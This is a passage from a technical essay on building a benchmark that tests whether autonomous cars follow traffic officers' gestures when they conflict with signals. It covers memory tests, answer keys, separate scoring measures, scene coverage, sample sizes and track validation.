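A tester can also measure recognition by counting how often the car enters a junction that has no traffic signal. If it enters in 95% of runs when the officer beckons and 5% when the officer raises an arm, the gesture changes the entry rate by 90 percentage points. Repeating the comparison at a red light shows whether the gesture still affects the car when a signal is present. A car that always stops would show no difference in either comparison.

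Without a single-cue test, a failure can be wrongly blamed on contradictory inputs, as results from *Fail2Drive* show. In one scenario, a wall blocks the road. Four of its five versions show a life-size picture of a road on the wall, so the camera image contradicts the lidar data. The four strongest learned systems went from a combined score of about 100 on the matching routes to zero. A score of zero means that they also failed in the version without a picture, so they apparently couldn't handle a wall across the road at all. The picture can't have misled one of the four, PlanT 2.0, because it doesn't use images and instead gets a list of objects from the simulator.

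Testers can't fully identify the cause of a failure from the conflict penalty alone. A bright lamp behind the officer might make the raised arm harder to see, so adding the signal could affect whether the software recognizes the gesture as well as how it chooses between the cues. In a modular system, engineers can check whether the software detected the gesture in the failed runs. If the system is a single network, the tester can move the signal head away from the officer in the camera image and see whether the penalty shrinks.

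### Hiding the officer

The nine cells don't test whether a car retains an instruction, and failure to do so was the fault behind the May 2026 collision. The memory test starts with a green signal and an officer who raises an arm. Once the car has stopped, a bus pulls up in the next lane and hides the officer for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The bus must leave the car's path clear, because otherwise the car would stay stopped whether or not it had retained the instruction.

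The car should wait for as long as the bus hides the officer. If the officer still has an arm raised when the bus leaves, the car should keep waiting. If the officer beckons it forward, it should go. If the officer is walking away along the pavement, it should follow the green light. Without this last ending, a car that obeys every instruction until it receives another would get a perfect score.

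| How long the car obeys | Hidden for 2 s | Hidden for 5 s | Hidden for 10 s | Officer walks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the officer is in view | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| For 3 s after losing sight of the officer | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Until it sees a new gesture | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Until a new gesture or evidence that the officer has finished | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

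Runs with the bus and the green light but no officer check that the car isn't simply waiting for the bus.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) describes a similar failure in a learned driving system. The system moved into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks. While its camera could see the traffic cones, it planned to return to its own lane, but once the cones left the image, it stayed in the wrong lane and often hit oncoming traffic. The cones were still visible in the lidar data, so poor sensor fusion may have contributed as much as the lack of memory.

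An instruction to go needs a different rule. If an officer beckons a car through a red light and a bus hides the officer before the car moves, the officer may have waved the crossing traffic through by then. The benchmark should count waiting as correct until the officer is visible again.

### Setting the right answer

Where the law gives a clear order of precedence, the answer key should follow it, so the officer's direction overrides the signal in both cells where the two conflict. "Go" means entering the junction when it is safe.

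Where the law is unclear, the answer key should list several acceptable actions. At a working signal in a state whose law doesn't rank flaggers, a car might wait for the flagger's next gesture or ask for remote help, but it shouldn't drive towards the workers. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a precedent for accepting several answers. For a selected moment in each of Waymo's recorded rare scenes, experts rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one had to score above 6. The benchmark measures how closely a system's path matches the rated ones. Five-second paths are too short for the officer test, in which a correct response may involve a long wait.

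The tester can check the answer key against expert judgment. Ten people who know the local rules, including police officers who direct traffic, could label each scene from the car's camera view without seeing the proposed answer. If each chose between "stop" and "go" at random, at least eight would agree 11% of the time, but at least nine would agree only 2% of the time, so nine is a reasonable threshold. If fewer than nine agree, the tester should accept more than one action or drop the scene. If the panel agrees on an answer that contradicts the statute, a lawyer needs to review the scene before it enters the benchmark.

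The key must also define each action so that software can check it. In this design, "stop" means the car stays behind the line until the officer or signal releases it. "Go" means the car enters the junction within 10 seconds of a complete gesture, if the way is clear, and leaves without a collision. The clock starts after the gesture because a half-raised arm can be ambiguous. A Chinese police-gesture dataset described in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) also delays its labels to give the software time to gather evidence.

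Defining infractions too strictly can create false failures. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered stop signs with textures such as snow and stickers, SimLingo committed stop infractions in 33% of scenarios, up from 6%. The system still identified the signs, but it stopped too far from the line to satisfy CARLA's rule. A contradiction test should accept an early stop and record its distance from the line separately.

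### Five scores instead of one

CARLA's driving score shows how a single number can reward the wrong behaviour. It multiplies the share of the route that a car completes by a penalty that shrinks with every infraction. Suppose a car keeps a fraction I of its score for each kilometre it drives. If it completes a fraction x of a route L km long, its expected score is

100 · x · I^(xL), which is highest at x = −1/(L ln I) when that value is below 1.

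Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their system on routes averaging 10.3 km. The formula gives x = 0.115, so to maximise its score the system should stop after 11.5% of the route, or about 1.2 km. When they made it stop early, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although it completed 11% of the route instead of 69%. They proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre, which removes the incentive to stop. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), version 2.1 of CARLA's leaderboard changed the penalty to encourage cars to finish.

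A contradiction benchmark could have the same flaw. Suppose it gives each run a starting score of 1 and subtracts 0.5 for disobeying a stop gesture, another 1 for a collision and 0.1 for failing to move when beckoned. One car always stops, while another obeys the officer in 85% of runs in each conflict cell, and a fifth of its failures to stop end in a collision.

| Result over the two conflict cells | Always stops | Obeys 85% of the time |
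|---|---|---|
| Correct when the officer raises an arm | 100% | 85% |
| Correct when the officer beckons | 0% | 85% |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 1.5% |
| Single score | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The car that can't follow half of the instructions wins. A larger deduction for blocking the road would reverse the order, but it could also make a dangerous car look acceptable. Separate scores leave that judgement to the reader:

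| Score | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Correct action | Share of runs with an acceptable action, for each cell |
| Collision | Share of runs with any contact, with the speed and the object hit |
| Needless stopping | Share of "go" runs in which the car stops without a reason or doesn't enter within 10 seconds |
| Delay | Extra time compared with a competent human driver in the same scene |
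| Requests for help | Share of runs with a request, and success with and without the answer |

A scripted assistant can answer each request after 20 seconds. A car that requests help every time may choose correctly in every run, but its delay and request scores will show that it depends on a person. In some runs, the assistant should give the wrong answer to test whether the car checks the answer against the scene.

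Published results support reporting these measures separately. In *DriveZero* (2026), a training reward for obeying red lights reduced violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six overall driving scores fell because the benchmark's score doesn't count red-light violations. Smirnova and colleagues found that planners with fewer collisions generally did better at obeying signs and reaching their destination. But the two measures were almost unrelated on routing scenes, though six of the nine planners scored zero there. When Xie and colleagues trained a basic version of their model on five times as much data, its driving score under unsafe instructions rose from 70.6 to 79.2, but the share of safe instructions it followed fell from 65% to 55%.

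The *DriveZero* measure counts a red-light violation only in scenes where the recorded human driver didn't commit one. This would exclude scenes where the driver crossed on red because an officer told them to, so the measure could neither reward nor penalise a car for obeying the officer.

### Choosing the scenes

Each cell needs many different scenes. A tester might vary eight factors: the officer's position, the officer's clothing, the light, the weather, the background, the approach speed, the crossing traffic and how much of the officer is visible. Three values for each factor give 6,561 combinations.

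*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) explains that developers usually measure coverage for one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three. The eight factors have 252 pairs of values, such as low sun with an orange vest, and 15 well-chosen scenes can include all of them. If a tester draws 400 scenes at random, giving each value an equal chance, the probability of missing at least one of the 1,512 combinations of three values is about 0.04%. Careful selection therefore matters most on a track, where a crew can stage only a few scenes.

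A list of factors doesn't capture who is directing whom. An officer may beckon the opposite lane while holding back the car's own lane, and a car that recognises the gesture but not whom it is meant for would go. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent a traffic scene as a graph, with road users as nodes and links for relations such as one car following another. Their software then looks for known patterns in the graph. They don't include a link for directing traffic, but a tester could add one from the officer to each lane the officer controls. Coverage would then include the share of scenes in which the officer is addressing somebody else.

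A benchmark can also test whether a car overreacts to signals not meant for it. About 400 extra runs could show an officer directing another lane, a pedestrian waving to a friend or a worker carrying a stop sign to a van. *Fail2Drive* includes similar cases, such as roadworks in a neighbouring lane, where the right response is to keep driving normally.

Real incidents can supply scenes that nobody would think to write. Xu and colleagues at Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving records for rare situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. None of the 11 categories in their dataset specifically covers people directing traffic, so a benchmark for scenes with traffic officers would need its own search.

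Testers could build scenarios from ordinary dashcam video. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns such video into closed-loop tests and applies the method to roadworks. Removing the other moving road users had little effect on the planners' overall scores, which suggests that the layout of the roadworks was the main difficulty. The planners received the scene as data, so these tests don't measure perception errors. For the officer benchmark, a tester could reconstruct a real incident and then create the other eight cells by varying it.

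An adversarial search can find further failures, but it selects scenes because a car failed in them. Those scenes and the ones from reported incidents therefore need a separate results table. The main success rates and conflict penalties should come only from the 400 scenes that the tester drew without looking at any car's results.

### Checking that each scene is solvable and consistent

Gerstenecker and colleagues checked their scenarios with a rule-based driver that receives exact information from the simulator. It succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes. Success by this kind of driver can show that the car had room to stop or a safe gap to enter, but not that the officer was visible.

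A contradiction benchmark therefore needs a second check. Several human drivers could watch the car's camera footage up to the last moment when the car could still respond comfortably, then say what the officer wants. If most of them can't tell, the tester should move the officer, start the gesture earlier or accept a cautious response. Failures in the remaining scenes are then more likely to be the car's fault.

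The sensor data need checking too. The camera, lidar and radar data should all place the officer at the same position at the same time, because the intended conflict is between the officer's gesture and the traffic light. If the lidar data place the officer a metre to the left of the position shown in the camera image, the car might lose track of the officer, and the tester would wrongly attribute the failure to the green light.

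Software can compare the nine cells automatically. When only the signal changes from red to green, the lidar data should stay the same, and the camera image should differ only around the lamp and its reflections. When the officer's arm moves, both should change. Each scene should come with a record of which sensors capture each cue, so that a tester can deliberately add a sensor conflict and compare the results with the consistent version.

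### Hidden tests and regional versions

Developers need some public scenes to check that their software works with the benchmark. The scenes used for scoring should stay on a server, where developers can submit a system but can't download the tests. Xu and colleagues withhold the expert ratings for their test scenes and include some cities only in the test set. Smirnova and colleagues split their maps into training and test sets before adding any signs, so the same street can't appear in both.

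The officer benchmark should also keep some actors, uniforms and junctions out of the public set. If a car obeys the officer in 95% of public conflicts but only 70% of hidden ones, it has probably learned features specific to the public scenes. *Fail2Drive* found several such shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 handled one roadworks layout perfectly but failed every time when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign.

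Repeated submissions can leak information even from a hidden test. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a system, each with a true success rate of 90%. If each version is tested on 400 independent runs, the best score will average about 93% through luck alone. The benchmark should limit the number of submissions and use new scenes for the final result.

A car also needs to take the version of the test for the region where it operates. Smirnova and colleagues found that an average of 92% of their 34 Russian signs had equivalents in the other Vienna Convention countries they checked, so much of a sign test can be reused. Officers' gestures may transfer less well. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* describes a dataset of 21 staged videos of eight Chinese police gestures, some recorded indoors, and identifies no other public dataset for recognising police gestures. A regional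 team would probably have to film local officers and write a new answer key. Each region's results should be reported separately, since an average over countries could hide a complete failure in one.

### How many runs each cell needs

For a success rate p measured over n independent runs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a 90% success rate, 100 runs give a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points, 400 runs give 2.9 and 1,600 give 1.5. Four hundred runs per cell is a reasonable compromise. With success rates of 95% and 60%, the conflict penalty of 35 points would then have a margin of about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a large penalty from a small one.

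The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a tester uses 40 junctions and makes ten small variations of each. If results at the same junction have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of runs is

400/(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 108,

and the margin grows from 2.9 to 5.7 points. TrafficSignBench, with its ten variants of each map, has this structure, although the actual correlation may be higher or lower than 0.3. New junctions and actors add more information than further variations of old ones.

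Repeating a scene with different random seeds shows how much a result varies by chance, but three runs of one scene still count as one scene. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw identical systems differ by more than one point on the CARLA leaderboard, where their best score was 5.6. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every system with three seeds and averaged the results.

Nine cells with 400 runs each make 3,600 runs. The memory test adds 1,200, with 400 for each of three lengths of time, and the scenes that test for overreaction add 400. At 45 seconds each, the 5,200 runs amount to 65 hours of simulated driving.

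The benchmark can identify a weakness and compare two software versions, but it can't prove that a failure is very rare. A car that passes all 400 runs in a cell could still fail in up to about 0.75% of similar encounters.

### Repeating part of the test on a track

Staging some of the benchmark's scenes physically would show whether the simulated results depend on the simulator. A crew could stage 25 scenes in four versions each, with the officer either raising an arm or beckoning, and the traffic signal either absent or contradicting the gesture. Together, the scenes should cover every pair of factor values that the crew can reproduce. Crossing traffic would be virtual for safety. At the pace of Fremont and colleagues' crew, the 100 runs would take eight people about four days.

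The tester should choose these scenes before seeing any simulated results, then publish all four combinations of simulated and track outcomes. Suppose another car produces these results:

| | Failed on the track | Passed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 5 | 5 |
| Passed in simulation | 5 | 85 |

The two settings agree in 90% of cases, but they would have agreed in 82% if each had passed 90% of runs at random. The simulation also missed half of the track failures, which would not show if only the overall agreement were reported.

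The track runs also give a rough check on the conflict penalty. With 50 runs with the officer alone and 50 with the officer contradicting the signal, a penalty of 35 points has a margin of error of about 15 points, even if all the runs are independent. That is enough to confirm that the penalty exists, but not to measure it precisely. If the penalty appears in simulation but not on the track, the tester should check the simulated officer and signal before asking the developer to change the car.

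### Objections to the design

Developers will train their cars for the benchmark, which is useful when it teaches a car to obey officers. But a car may also learn to recognize the benchmark's actors or its usual sequence of events. Hidden scenes reduce that risk but can't remove it, because the scenes in any benchmark share a style. Replacing a third of the hidden scenes each year would help, as long as testers keep some old ones to compare results over time.

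Another objection is that conflicts are far more common in the benchmark than on the road. That would be a serious flaw if the benchmark claimed to estimate a crash rate, but it measures success once a conflict has occurred. Road data can supply the frequency. At the rates assumed in the section on road miles (one conflicting officer every 10,000 miles, with 5% beckoning through a red light), a car that handles 90% of the stop gestures and 60% of the beckoning gestures correctly fails in

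0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 11.5%

of encounters, or about once every 87,000 miles. The estimate is only as good as the assumed frequencies and the match between the benchmark's scenes and real ones.

Cost is a stronger objection to the track test than to the simulation. Ten simulators running at normal speed would finish the 5,200 simulated runs in under seven hours. Most of the expense would come from filming officers, checking the law and having experts label the scenes. Several developers could share that cost, and a small company could start with only the four officer cells used on the track. It could not check ordinary signal-following or memory that way, but it could still calculate the conflict penalty.

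Commercial developers are unlikely to hand over their software, but they could run the hidden scenes on their own computers while an independent observer records the results. The simulated sensor data may not match the data from a company's own cameras and lidar, so the car might fail because the data is unfamiliar. If a robotaxi handles ordinary green lights on the road but fails them in the cells with only a traffic signal, the tester should suspect the simulation first.

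A track test needs only the finished car, but the operator still has to provide one. A regulator could make the test a condition of a permit. Without such a requirement, companies with poor results may keep them private, and the published scores would make the industry look better than it is. Companies could reduce this bias by announcing each test in advance and agreeing to publish the result.

Publishing failures could also help an attacker. For example, a report that a particular car obeys anyone in an orange vest who beckons it through a red light would show how to cause a crash. The tester should give the developer the full recording and time to repair the fault, and publish the success rate for each cell without the exact clothing, position and gesture. If a car regularly ignores real officers, the tester should warn the police right away, even if the developer hasn't finished the repair,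 because officers may step in front of it.
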